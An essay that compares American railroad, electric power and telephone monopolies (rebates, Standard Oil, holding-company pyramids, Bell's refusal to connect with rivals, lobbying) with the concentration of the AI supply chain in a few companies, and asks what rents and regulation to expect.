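# What railroad, electricity and telephone monopolies suggest about concentrated power in advanced AI

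## General-purpose technologies, monopoly rents and the AI supply chain

In the United States, railroads, electric power and the telephone each spread to most of the economy within a few decades, and a few companies came to control most of each industry. Farmers, manufacturers and households that depended on the service paid the prices those companies set. From the 1870s onward, state legislatures, Congress and the courts found ways to limit what the owners could charge, whom they could turn away and what else they could own. Advanced AI now depends on a similarly small number of companies to make the chips, run the data centres and train the most capable models. What do the earlier cases suggest people should expect if a few companies control advanced AI, and what should governments do?

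Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has drawn the comparison himself. "We see a future where intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water," he told an infrastructure summit in Washington on 11 March 2026, adding that people would buy it from OpenAI on a meter, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports. He also wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*. The phrase comes from the energy industry, which never fulfilled that promise.

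Altman was describing a way of selling, but in American law a "utility" also has obligations to serve the public, charge fair prices and treat like customers alike. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists businesses that have come under such rules, including grain elevators, slaughterhouses, banks and blacksmiths who shod horses, as well as railroads and power companies. Lawmakers chose them by resemblance rather than by a strict checklist. The businesses tended to supply something that other activities needed, sell services that customers could not trade among themselves, and operate where competition worked badly.

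### What makes a technology general-purpose

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the industries that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed these criteria in 1995, and Jovanovic and Rousseau applied them to American data in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005). They point out that most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, so no clear line separates general-purpose technologies from others.

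General-purpose technologies can differ widely in how fast they spread and how fast their prices fall. Jovanovic and Rousseau's "General Purpose Technologies" dates the start of each one from when it reaches a one per cent share in the median sector. For electricity, that means one per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, which it reached in 1894. Its adoption levelled off around 1929. Information technology, dated from 1971, spread more slowly and less evenly, but its price fell at least 100 times faster. Electricity was also slow to raise productivity. Productivity growth dropped in the 1890s and picked up only after 1915, when factories fitted machines with their own motors and central power grids became common. Power companies had been merging for more than a decade by then, which means that much of the contest over ownership came before most of the benefit.

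Jovanovic and Rousseau list steam, electricity, internal combustion and information technology as general-purpose technologies, and railroads qualify as the major transport use of steam. The telephone is a weaker candidate. It reached nearly every home and business, but economists seldom list it separately, and it is easier to see as a branch of communications technology. It belongs in the comparison mainly because of how one company came to control it.

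AI fits the definition of a general-purpose technology well. Altman told the Washington audience that AI had moved in a few months from simple coding help to complex tasks across knowledge work. He described entrepreneurs in India trying to run companies with no staff, using AI to write software, handle legal work and answer customers. Altman sells the product, so the anecdote deserves some caution, but AI clearly has a wide range of uses. New products built on AI models have appeared almost daily since ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the definition requires this kind of follow-on invention.

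### Rent, market power and bottlenecks

Monopoly rent is income above what a supplier needs to stay in business, which it earns because its customers lack a good alternative. Suppose one railroad serves a farm town. Carrying a carload of wheat to market costs the railroad $20, including wages, fuel, repairs and the return investors require to keep their money in the line. The farmers' only other route is by wagon to a river landing, at $50 a carload. The railroad can therefore charge $49 and still carry all the wheat. Of that, $29 is rent, or $29,000 a year on 1,000 carloads. If a second railroad reached the town and competed on price, the rate would fall towards $20 and the rent would disappear.

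Suppose that better locomotives cut the railroad's cost to $10, while better roads cut the wagon's to $46. The railroad lowers its rate to $45. Farmers pay $4 less than before, but the rent has risen from $29 to $35. A falling price therefore doesn't prove that rent is absent, which matters for any industry whose costs are dropping quickly. The price American households paid for electricity fell from about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour at the start of the twentieth century to 5.6 cents in 1932, while a few owners acquired most of the industry.

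A company that charges $10 for AI output costing $2 to generate earns no monopoly rent if it needs the whole $8 difference to recover what it spent on training the model, including a fair return for the risk that the model would fail. An outsider cannot distinguish this case from one in which the $8 is rent without seeing the company's books, which helps explain why the state commissions that regulated electric companies also prescribed how those companies kept their accounts.

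Three terms describe where rent comes from. Market power is the ability to hold prices above cost, or impose worse terms, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A bottleneck is a facility or input that customers or rivals must use and cannot cheaply bypass, like the only track into a town. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more could. For example, a second track beside the first would add greatly to the cost, but there would be no more wheat to ship. Sitaraman adds the functional monopoly, where rivals exist but switching costs or the circumstances of the sale leave some customers with only one real choice.

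Market power can be very local. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* notes that railroads competed for long-haul traffic but faced no competition on short runs. A farmer at a country station could not bargain with competing railroads, as a shipper in a big city on the same line could.

### How the three industries took shape

American railroads began in the 1830s as short local lines, mostly in the Northeast. The network grew from 3,000 miles in 1840 to 30,000 in 1860 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916, according to *Rail Track Mileage and Number of Class I Rail Carriers*. In the 1870s, state legislatures influenced by the Grangers, a farmers' movement, passed laws to control railroads, and the Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877. In 1886 the Court struck down an Illinois statute and held that only Congress could regulate commerce between states. Congress passed the Interstate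 Commerce Act the next year, making railroads the first industry under federal regulation. Railroads continued to consolidate, and by 1906 seven groups of owners controlled about two-thirds of the mileage and 85 per cent of railroad earnings, according to *Consolidations*. In 1980, with several railroads bankrupt, Congress let the companies set their own rates again.

Electric power started as a business in September 1882, when Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York began supplying 59 customers. Only 8 per cent of American dwellings had electricity in 1907. By 1932, 67 per cent had it, but only 11 per cent of farms did. Ownership became concentrated in holding companies, which owned controlling shares in other companies. At their peak in the late 1920s, the 16 largest controlled more than three-quarters of the country's generation. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin set up regulatory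 commissions in 1907, and more than 20 states soon followed. The federal government did not regulate the holding companies until 1935.

The telephone went from near-monopoly to competition and back. On 1 January 1894 the Bell System ran 89 per cent of the country's 266,000 telephones. Its patents expired in 1894 and 1895, rivals entered the market, and by 1908 there were 6.1 million telephones, according to *Bell System response to automatic telephony*. Bell and the independent companies did not connect their exchanges, so a subscriber to one could not call a subscriber to the other (Mueller, 1997, *Universal Service*). In 1913 a letter from AT&T, Bell's parent company, persuaded the federal government not to sue to break up the company. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* reports that the letter also set the terms on which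 AT&T bought out rivals for the next two decades. Congress eased such mergers in 1921 and passed a general communications law in 1934. By the eve of AT&T's break-up in 1984, 92 per cent of households had a telephone. Mueller argues that the earlier rivalry between unconnected systems pushed lines out across the country, though many people credit the regulated monopoly.

### What each layer of AI supply sells to the next

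No single company produces AI from start to finish. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the supply chain into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. They argue for regulating several of these layers, but they took the division from accounts by investors and industry analysts, so a reader can accept it without accepting the regulation they propose.

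The hardware layer is itself a supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* puts their 2023 price at $150 million to $200 million each. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses those machines to make chips for other firms. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, pays TSMC to manufacture them, and then sells them.

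Many of those chips go to cloud companies, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They rent out compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Customers who build on one cloud often find it expensive to leave because of multi-year contracts, fees for moving data out and staff who know only that system.

A model developer uses compute and large quantities of data to train a model, then sells access to it, usually through an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send requests and receive the model's output. Developers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or produces. Altman had this meter in mind, and IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* reports his prediction as a move from subscriptions to payment by the unit. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters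 anyone can download and run. A downloaded model is more like a good than a service, because its publisher cannot later raise the price of that copy or cut off the supply, although the user still needs chips to run it.

Narechania and Sitaraman trace one request from the application, the product the public sees, down through the layers as they stood in 2024. A question typed into ChatGPT went to the GPT-4 model, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which used chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC. The subscriber's payment helped to support every company on that path, so an application's price is a poor guide to which layer earns a rent. If Nvidia charges well above cost for a chip, the application company pays that rent as part of its expenses. Applications can therefore compete fiercely even when competition is weak in a layer beneath them.

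Some companies also operate in more than one layer. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google have been expanding from the cloud into the other layers. OpenAI sells both a model and the best-known application that uses it. Many startups depend on models that other companies own, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. When a model's owner also sells applications, a startup may have to buy its most important input from a competitor. Coal mines had the same problem when the only railroad serving them also owned mines.

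### Five public responses

Governments answered the older monopolies with five kinds of measure, often in combination:

- Common carriage binds a business by law to serve all comers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- Rate regulation has a public commission set prices, usually from the company's costs plus an allowed return on its capital, while public ownership puts the government itself in the business, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did in electricity from 1933.
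- Structural separation forbids the owner of a bottleneck to own businesses that depend on it.
- Antitrust law allows governments and injured parties to sue companies that monopolise a market or conspire with their rivals.
- Supervised agreements let competitors coordinate on terms that a public authority approves and monitors.

Sitaraman and Narechania stress that antitrust enforcement generally begins after harm has occurred and proceeds lawsuit by lawsuit, whereas utility rules shape the market beforehand. They want such rules for AI soon, because delay gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. They reject the objection that the technology moves too fast, arguing that the supply chain's structure changes much more slowly than the products do.

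The older record only partly supports that argument. The Interstate Commerce Act came nearly two decades before the seven railroad groups reached their 1906 position, and it did not stop them. According to the National Archives, the act's terms often contradicted one another and it was not very effective in practice. In telephones, the dominant company wanted regulation. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, coined the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service" in 1907, when competition with the independents was fiercest, and Mueller shows that the Bell System used the idea to argue for turning the whole industry into a regulated monopoly.

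## How railroads, electric companies and the Bell System earned monopoly rents

### Why a shorter trip could cost more

Most of a railroad's yearly expenses did not vary with traffic. According to Ripley (1912), in *Railroads*, American railroads paid out $1,822 million in 1910, and about 27 per cent of that went on interest and taxes, which stayed the same however much freight moved. Many running costs barely changed with traffic either. Wooden ties rotted on quiet lines as well as busy ones, and a locomotive burned about a third as much coal moving only its own weight as hauling a loaded train. Ripley, a Harvard economist, estimated how much of each kind of expense varied with traffic, and his figures together imply that no more than about a third of the total did. He also cites two lines of about 530 miles each, one in Ireland and one in the north of England. The English line carried forty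 times the traffic but spent only eight times as much maintaining its track and structures.

An extra carload cost a railroad little to carry, so any rate above that small cost helped to pay the bondholders. Where two lines joined the same cities, each could gain by undercutting the other, and rates fell towards the cost of carrying an extra carload, which was too low to keep either line solvent. Railroads had to make up the difference by charging higher rates at stations that only one railroad served.

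Suppose a railroad runs from a port to a city 400 miles inland and passes a small town at mile 250. Each place receives 1,000 carloads a year. An extra carload costs the railroad $12 to move to the town and $18 to move to the city. Fixed costs are $30,000 a year, including a fair return to investors. Rival lines charge $25 a carload to the city, and the railroad has to match that rate, so the city's freight contributes $7,000 towards the fixed costs. The town's freight has to cover the other $23,000, or $23 a carload, which brings its rate to $35. Shippers therefore pay $10 more for the shorter trip, even though the railroad earns no monopoly rent.

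The town would be worse off if the railroad gave up the city traffic, because the town's rate would then have to rise to $42 to cover the whole $30,000. But the railroad may be able to charge the town more than $35. If the next-best route, by river and wagon, costs $60, the railroad can charge $59 and collect $24,000 a year in rent. A shipper in the town cannot tell from the rates alone whether they only cover the railroad's costs or also include rent.

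Ripley collected examples from all over the country of railroads charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one. A merchant in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, bought a carload of potatoes in Rochester, New York, and booked it through to Philadelphia, because the rate there was lower than the rate to Wilkes-Barre, which was 143 miles nearer. He unloaded the potatoes at Wilkes-Barre and paid the $48 Philadelphia rate. The Lehigh Valley Railroad then billed him another $12 because the potatoes had not gone on to Philadelphia. The rate for small lots of cotton cloth from Boston was $1.79 per hundred pounds to Denver but $1.50 to San Francisco, 1,400 miles farther.

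Rates like these could determine which cities grew. Chattanooga was 151 miles closer to New York than Nashville was on the direct line, but the rate on first-class goods from New York was $1.14 per hundred pounds to Chattanooga and 91 cents to Nashville. Nashville wholesalers could sell New York goods for slightly less than Chattanooga wholesalers, even at the country stations nearest Chattanooga.

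The best-known defence of charging nearer shippers more than distant ones came from the economist Arthur Hadley. He described oyster growers on the Delaware coast who could afford $1 per hundred pounds to ship to Philadelphia but filled only half a railroad car, too little to cover the cost of running it. The railroad filled the other half with oysters from growers further off, who had another route to market and would ship by rail only at 75 cents. The nearer growers protested until the railroad showed them that it would otherwise not run the car.

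Ripley found this argument convincing only where cheap long-distance freight was a small part of a line's business. Where it was most of the business, very low rates put the line's finances at risk and left local shippers to cover the fixed costs. He also found that railroads cut long-distance rates by more than competition required. A line hauling bananas from Charleston charged 43 cents to Danville, Virginia, but 20 cents to Lynchburg, 66 miles farther on. Competition from bananas shipped through Baltimore required a lower rate to Lynchburg, but only as low as 33 cents.

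### Standard Oil and the secret rebate

Differences in rates between places were visible because railroads printed their rates. Railroads also charged some customers less than others through rebates, which were refunds of part of the printed rate. A railroad with high fixed costs wanted a large shipper's steady traffic, and a secret refund won that traffic without lowering the rate for everyone else.

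According to Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, the oil refiner Standard Oil received railroad rebates from 1868 onward. In an early deal with the Lake Shore Railroad, the company promised to supply sixty carloads of oil a day from Cleveland. The railroad's executives said this would let them run trains carrying only oil, cut the round trip to New York from thirty days to ten, and reduce their investment in cars from $900,000 to $300,000. Standard could not fill sixty cars a day on its own, so it had to bring in other Cleveland refiners.

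In some later years Standard also received drawbacks, which were payments from the railroads on oil that its competitors shipped. The boldest plan was the South Improvement contract of 1871–72 between the major railroads and one favoured refiner in each refining centre. On a nominal rate of $2.00 a barrel, the favoured refiner would get back 50 cents on each barrel it shipped and 50 cents on each barrel an independent refiner shipped. If it shipped 1,000 barrels and its rivals shipped another 1,000, it would pay $2,000 and get $1,000 back, so its net rate would be $1 a barrel while its rivals paid $2.

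Opposition in the oil industry killed the contract in March 1872, before any oil had shipped under it. Standard still bought all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries in 1871 and 1872. Its lawyers later pointed out that some of those purchases began before anyone signed the contract. Crane replies that the parties had settled the terms by late 1871, that word had spread, and that Rockefeller used the contract to persuade rivals to sell.

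Railroads kept giving Standard rebates after the plan ended. Later in 1872, the public believed that all the oil-carrying railroads were charging agreed, equal rates. Standard was getting back 25 cents a barrel at the time, according to its own executive Henry Flagler, whose account appears in *Laying the Foundations of a Trust* by Ida Tarbell, the journalist whose history of the company helped bring on the government's lawsuit. Werden's *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development of Limiting Principles for Section 2* describes a case that reached a federal court in 1887, in which a railroad charged a small refiner 250 per cent more than Standard and gave Standard the entire difference. By 1878 the company controlled 95 per cent of the American oil business, according to Montague's 1903 history of it.

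Economists still disagree about who was exploiting whom. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* treats the rebates as ordinary business. It argues that railroads gave rebates to shippers of many goods, and that the rebates shared the savings railroads made when large shippers filled trains and when Rockefeller built tank cars they were reluctant to pay for. Klein (2012), in *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, opposes a similar argument by Michael Reksulak and William Shughart.

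Granitz and Klein (1996) give a rival account in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*. The railroads had agreed how to divide the oil traffic, but each could gain by cheating. Standard Oil shipped over all of them, so it could move its own oil to whichever line had fallen below its share. In return, the railroads charged other refiners more, which helped Standard buy them and kept new ones out. On this view, the bottleneck was transport, since almost anyone could build a refinery, and Standard's power over prices disappeared whenever the railroads' agreement broke down. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls this the dominant theory, though he thinks Standard's success is still poorly understood.

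Crane answers "both yes and no" to whether the savings justified the payments, and his evidence is strongest on the drawbacks. Standard described its payments from the New York Central as fees for storing other refiners' oil. Part of the fee was a flat 18 cents a barrel, which could plausibly cover storage. The rest was 10 per cent of the freight charge, which depended on how far the oil travelled, not on how long it was stored. The parties also calculated the 10 per cent on Standard's nominal rate, regardless of what the independent refiner actually paid. If the railroad secretly gave an independent a discount, Standard's payment stayed the same and took a larger share of the reduced charge. It is hard to see how cost savings would produce that formula.

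The cost-sharing account therefore probably explains part of the rebates but little of the drawbacks. If Granitz and Klein are right, the railroads and Standard shared a rent that came from independent refiners, oil producers who had one main buyer, and people who bought kerosene.

### From rate wars to a few owners

Railroads could not survive for long on rates near the cost of carrying an extra carload. McNish describes the usual pattern in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*. Governments chartered duplicate lines to encourage competition, and the railroads overbuilt, fought over prices, and then went bankrupt, merged or formed pools to divide up the traffic. Each outcome tended to leave customers paying monopoly prices.

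The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned pools, which made merger the safer option, and the largest wave of mergers came in the two years after 1898. By 1906 most of the mileage belonged to the seven groups described earlier: the Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania, Morgan, Harriman, Hill, Gould and Rock Island interests. Ripley reports that a special investigation in 1905 found that thirty-nine people could have filled a majority of the seats on the boards of practically every railroad east of the Mississippi. Edward Harriman, who ran the Union Pacific, told federal investigators that he would go on buying other lines "as long as I live."

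Freight rates fell for almost a generation after 1873, then rose from about 1900. Ripley attributes the rise directly to consolidation, but he concedes that prices in general were also climbing, so the mergers probably account for only part of it. The evidence is clearer in some individual cases. Between 1894 and 1903, the railroads raised the rate on Georgia lumber bound for the Ohio River by three or four cents per hundred pounds, to 13 or 14 cents. In April 1903 they added another two cents, although they were carrying far more lumber than before. The increase cost shippers at least $132,000 a year. The Interstate Commerce Commission sided with the lumbermen, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1907, after the railroads had collected the extra money for four years.

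Mergers also weakened Hadley's defence of high local rates, because that defence depended on railroads having rivals at the far end of the line. By 1912 Ripley thought it absurd to speak of railroad competition in much of the South, where towns still paid more for shorter trips.

### Insull and the price of a kilowatt

Samuel Insull took over one of Chicago's many small electric companies in 1892. He understood earlier than most of his competitors that electric companies had the same problem as railroads, in a more extreme form. They could not store power cheaply, so they needed enough equipment to meet the year's peak demand, and most of it sat idle the rest of the time.

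Suppose each kilowatt of generators and wiring costs $30 a year in interest and wear. A household that uses a kilowatt for one hour every evening buys 365 kilowatt-hours a year, so the fixed cost is 8.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a workshop that uses a kilowatt for ten hours every day, and so buys 3,650 kilowatt-hours, it is 0.8 cents. If the workshop closes before the household lights its lamps, the same kilowatt of plant can serve both, and the average fixed cost falls slightly further. Engineers call the ratio of average use to peak use the load factor, and Insull built his company around raising it. He sought customers whose busy hours fell at different times, such as streetcar lines, ice makers and offices, and charged them according to their peak demand as well as their total use. From 1903 he also installed steam turbines much larger than any that American power companies had used,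 which made each kilowatt-hour cheaper to generate.

Here scale did lower costs, and Insull's customers paid less over time. But he had other ways of discouraging competition. During the 1890s he bought up rivals in central Chicago and acquired exclusive local rights to the equipment of the leading American manufacturers, so a new company could obtain a licence but have no equipment to install. He also set prices as the railroads did. A factory or large hotel got a low rate because it could run its own steam engine and generator. Households had no such alternative and paid much more per unit, though not all of the difference was rent, because they also cost more per unit to serve.

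### One dollar and sixty-four

Small-town electric companies struggled to raise money and hire engineers. Holding companies began as a way to do both on better terms by owning many of these companies. The structure also let a few people control far more property than they had paid for.

A typical company raised about half its capital from bonds and non-voting shares, which gave their owners a fixed payment and no say in the business. Voting shares supplied the other half, and whoever held just over half of those controlled the company. Just over a quarter of the capital was therefore enough for control. A holding company could raise that quarter in the same way, and so could a second holding company above it.

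| Company | Total capital | Voting shares | Stake that gives control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company, which generates and sells power | $64 | $32 | $16 |
| Lower holding company | $16 | $8 | $4 |
| Upper holding company | $4 | $2 | $1 |

One dollar at the top controls $64 of power stations and wires at the bottom, and a third holding company would raise that to $256. Some real pyramids had more layers, and where thousands of small investors held the voting shares, much less than half of those shares was often enough for control.

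The same structure magnified profits. Suppose that the operating company earns 8 per cent on its $64 and that bondholders and non-voting shareholders at every level receive 6 per cent. The operating company's voting shares then earn 10 per cent, the lower holding company's earn 14, and the upper holding company's earn 22. Customers pay no more than before, so this gain isn't monopoly rent. Now suppose that the operating company's earnings fall from 8 per cent to 5. It can still pay everyone it owes and make a small profit, but the upper holding company receives 8 cents when it owes 12, and goes bankrupt.

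Electric holding companies earned monopoly rent through the fees they charged for engineering, construction, purchasing and financial services. They sold these services to operating companies they controlled, which could not realistically refuse the price. An operating company counted the fee as a cost, and a state commission that set electricity rates from costs would let it recover the fee from customers. If a service cost the parent $100,000 to provide and the parent charged $200,000, households paid the extra $100,000 through their bills and the parent kept it as profit. The parent was usually in another state, where the commission could not inspect its accounts. Howard Hopson of Associated Gas and Electric was the most notorious for charging such fees, which he did through service firms he personally owned. A jury convicted him of fraud in 1940.

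By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity business. Insull's group was among the largest, with roughly a tenth of the country's power and companies in more than thirty states. In 1928 and 1929 he had put two new investment companies on top of his pyramid, partly to keep an outside investor, Cyrus Eaton, from taking control. In 1930 he borrowed heavily from banks to buy Eaton out and pledged shares in his own companies as security. As share prices fell, the banks demanded more shares, until he had none left. His main holding company, Middle West Utilities, went into receivership in April 1932. Insull left for Europe, and after his forced return juries acquitted him in three trials.

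Hundreds of thousands of small investors lost money, while most of the operating companies kept supplying electricity and earning income. Three years later, Congress ordered the pyramids broken up.

### Bell's patents and its closed network

Telephone rents first came from a legal monopoly. Alexander Graham Bell's patents of 1876 and 1877 covered the basic device, and the company that owned them brought about 600 lawsuits to enforce them. It leased telephones rather than selling them, and licensed local operating companies in exchange for part of their shares. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, gave up its telephone business in 1879 in return for a fifth of Bell's rental income while the patents lasted. Gerald Brock, in *The Telecommunications Industry* (1981), puts Bell's return on investment in the patent years at about 46 per cent.

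When Bell's patents expired, thousands of independent companies and farmers' cooperatives entered the telephone business. Many began in small towns and rural areas that Bell had ignored, while others competed with it directly in the cities. By 1907 they ran about half of the country's telephones. Bell's revenue per telephone roughly halved between 1895 and 1907, and its return on investment fell to about 8 per cent, by Brock's figures. Some of the fall in revenue came from Bell signing up more households and shared lines, which paid less. But the drop in its return is hard to explain without the competition, and it gives some idea of how large the monopoly rent had been.

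Bell responded by refusing to connect with the independents' exchanges and by keeping their subscribers off its long-distance lines, which were the best in the country. Suppose a town has 1,000 Bell subscribers and 600 independent ones. A shopkeeper who wants all of them as customers has to rent two telephones. A household that can afford only one will tend to choose the larger network and stay even if Bell charges somewhat more. If the two exchanges were connected, either subscription would reach all 1,600 people, and Bell would have to compete on price and quality. Refusing to connect therefore protected the larger network most and let it earn rents from its size.

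Milton Mueller's history shows that many independent telephone companies also did not want to connect their networks with Bell's, because a separate network gave them something of their own to sell. Bell's policy of refusing connection hurt the independents most where they had no long-distance network to match Bell's. Bell's manufacturing company, Western Electric, also declined for years to sell them equipment, and around 1902 AT&T secretly bought control of Kellogg, one of their main suppliers. The purchase was reversed after a court challenge.

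Around 1907, bankers allied with J. P. Morgan took control of AT&T, and Theodore Vail returned as president. The company started buying independent telephone companies in large numbers. It also offered connections to independents that didn't compete with it, on terms that barred them from connecting with those that did. This divided the independents, because a rural company that gained access to Bell's long-distance lines no longer had much reason to help build a rival system. By the mid-1930s Bell owned about four in five of the country's telephones.

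### How much of the gain the owners kept

The rents were large for the people who collected them, but they were not necessarily large relative to the technology's total benefit to the country. The best evidence on that comparison comes from railroads.

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same freight by canal, river and wagon instead of by rail. He called this difference the social saving. It was about 2.7 per cent of national output for farm products, and he judged that it was below 5 per cent for all freight. The small figure surprised many readers, who had assumed that America could hardly have grown without railroads.

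Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck revisited the question in 2016 with maps of the whole transport network and county-level land values. They measured each county's access to markets everywhere, which let them account for how a new line could help or harm distant counties. They estimated that removing the railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent, a loss worth about 3.2 per cent of national output each year. Their method differs greatly from Fogel's, but their estimate for agriculture is only slightly higher. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg included manufacturing and found a much larger total effect, estimating that losing the railroads would have lowered the economy's productivity by a quarter or more.

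These studies measure the gain without dividing it between owners and users, but they offer some clues about the split. The rise in farmland values reflected what farmers had left after paying the railroads' actual rates, so Donaldson and Hornbeck's 3.2 per cent went to users of the railroads and none to the railroads as such. In the same year American railroads paid their shareholders less than 1 per cent of national output in dividends. The comparison is rough because part of those dividends was the normal return on money invested, and dividends miss what insiders earned from construction contracts and share dealing.

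In his earlier book on the Union Pacific, the eastern part of the first railroad to the Pacific coast, Fogel directly estimated the returns from a single line. The company's return on its construction cost averaged 11.6 per cent a year during the 1870s, while the return to the economy as a whole, which he inferred mainly from rising land values along the route, was 29.9 per cent. On those figures, the owners kept about two-fifths of the gain. Their share may well have been smaller than on a typical line, because the route crossed almost empty country where land had previously had little value.

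On balance, the evidence suggests that users received more of the benefit than owners did, even at the height of railroad power. But monopoly rent fell heavily on particular places and businesses, such as Cleveland refiners and farmers served by only one railroad. This helps explain why the farmers' movements were so angry in decades when the average freight rate was falling.

### What the rents had in common

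In all three industries, monopoly rent depended on a connection that some customers could not do without: the track through their town, the wire into their house, or the telephone exchange that served most of their neighbours. Owners charged each group of customers according to its alternatives. A railroad could lose money at one end of its line while collecting rent in the middle, and a power company could sell cheaply to a factory while charging the houses next door high prices.

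High fixed costs made single ownership likely, but they explain less of the rent than the companies usually claimed. Bell already had scale in 1894, and its return still collapsed once competitors could enter the market. If Granitz and Klein are right, Standard's power over oil prices lasted only as long as the railroads' agreement. To keep their rents, owners also had to control the terms on which rivals could reach customers, which they did through drawbacks, exclusive equipment rights and refusals to connect.

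Much of the monopoly rent did not appear in published prices. Shippers could read the printed freight rates without learning about the rebates, and household electricity bills did not list the fees that suppliers paid to their parent companies. Anyone looking for rents in AI would probably learn more from the contracts between chip makers, cloud companies and model developers than from advertised token prices.

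## How monopoly rents became political influence

Monopoly rent gives a company both a reason to influence government and the money to do it. The farm-town railroad described earlier collected $29,000 a year in rent, and a law that held its rate to cost would have taken all of it. The owners would have gained by spending any smaller sum each year to stop the law. If 100 farmers shared the town's traffic equally, each stood to gain $290 a year from the law whether or not he helped pay for the campaign to pass it, so each had much less reason to spend than the owners did.

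### Land grants, free passes and Crédit Mobilier

Railroads sought favours from government before they earned anything. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress granted them about 130 million acres of public land. An 1862 act gave the Union Pacific and Central Pacific land and government loans for each mile they built. In 1864 Congress doubled the land grants and let both companies borrow from private lenders, who would be repaid before the government. Congressional investigators later found that while the 1864 bill was pending, the Union Pacific had given a lobbyist, Joseph Stewart, about $250,000 in bonds. Stewart refused to say who had ended up with the bonds, and the House jailed him for contempt.

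The Union Pacific's leading shareholders also owned Crédit Mobilier, the company they hired to build the line. If the railroad paid $50,000 for a mile of track that cost $30,000 to build, the shareholders kept the other $20,000 and the railroad was left with the debt. In his book on the Union Pacific, Robert Fogel estimated the promoters' profit at between $13 million and $16.5 million.

In the winter of 1867–68 Oakes Ames, a Massachusetts congressman and one of those shareholders, sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members of Congress for $100 each, when they were worth at least twice that. Some members paid for their shares out of the dividends. Ames wrote to a fellow investor that he had placed the shares "where they will do most good to us". The New York *Sun* published Ames's letters in 1872, and the House censured him and one other member the next year.

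Ames cannot have sold the shares to win the land grants, because Congress had already made them. He more likely wanted to prevent interference, since one congressman was then pressing for federal control of the Union Pacific's rates. House investigators concluded that Ames meant to influence the members who bought shares, but that most of them had not realized this. There is therefore much stronger evidence that he tried to buy influence than that he gained any.

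Carrying an extra passenger cost a railroad very little, so free passes were a cheap favour to give officials. The Interstate Commerce Commission found in 1891 that the Boston and Maine was carrying senior state officials and members of legislative railroad committees for free. Passes usually lasted a year, so a legislator who wanted to keep riding for free had to stay on good terms with the company. Congress banned most free passes in 1906.

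In 1926 the electricity magnate Samuel Insull gave $125,000 to the US Senate campaign of Frank Smith, chairman of the Illinois commission that set his companies' rates. This was more than a quarter of the roughly $450,000 spent on Smith's primary campaign. Smith won the election, but the Senate refused to seat him.

### Western Union and the election of 1876

By the 1870s Western Union carried most of the country's long-distance telegrams. The Associated Press, which supplied newspapers with national news, got favourable rates from Western Union and in return agreed not to support rival telegraph lines. William Henry Smith, who ran the association's western branch, was a friend of Rutherford Hayes, the Republican candidate for president in 1876. Hayes lost the popular vote to Samuel Tilden but won the electoral vote 185 to 184, after a commission awarded him every disputed state on a party-line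 vote.

Critics then and since have accused the Associated Press of slanting its news towards Hayes, and Western Union of secretly showing Democrats' telegrams to Hayes's allies while the result was in dispute. Tim Wu repeats both accusations in *The Master Switch* (2010). Smith's partisanship is well documented. His letters to Hayes survive, he worked for Hayes's nomination, and Hayes later made him collector of customs in Chicago. The evidence for the leak is much thinner and consists largely of inference and accusations made at the time.

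A later leak is well documented. In January 1877 congressional committees demanded the campaign's telegrams, and Western Union, after resisting, handed over about 30,000. Several hundred reached the Republican *New-York Tribune*, which decoded them and published them in October 1878. They showed Tilden's associates, including his nephew, negotiating to buy electoral votes. The leak damaged Tilden, but Hayes was already president. Nobody has shown that the wire service or the telegraph company decided the 1876 election, and most newspapers were openly partisan. The episode shows how much political material a single communications company could hold.

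### The electric industry's campaign in schools and newspapers

In the 1920s the National Electric Light Association, the electric companies' trade body, ran a publicity campaign to keep cities and the federal government out of the power business. The Federal Trade Commission investigated the campaign from 1928 to 1935 and found that the industry had reviewed school textbooks, pressed publishers to change passages that favoured public ownership, paid professors and supplied speakers to schools and clubs. An Oregon firm financed by utilities sent ready-made editorials to about 14,000 newspapers, which could print them without saying who had paid. One power company's parent put more than $10 million into buying shares in newspapers or lending to them. The commission judged the industry's campaign probably the largest peacetime propaganda effort that private interests had run in the country.

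The campaign aimed to persuade the public that electric companies should stay in private hands. Merlin Aylesworth, the association's managing director, told members not to worry about the cost, because "the public pays the expense". Companies passed the cost on to customers through their rates, as they did with the inflated fees they paid to their parent companies.

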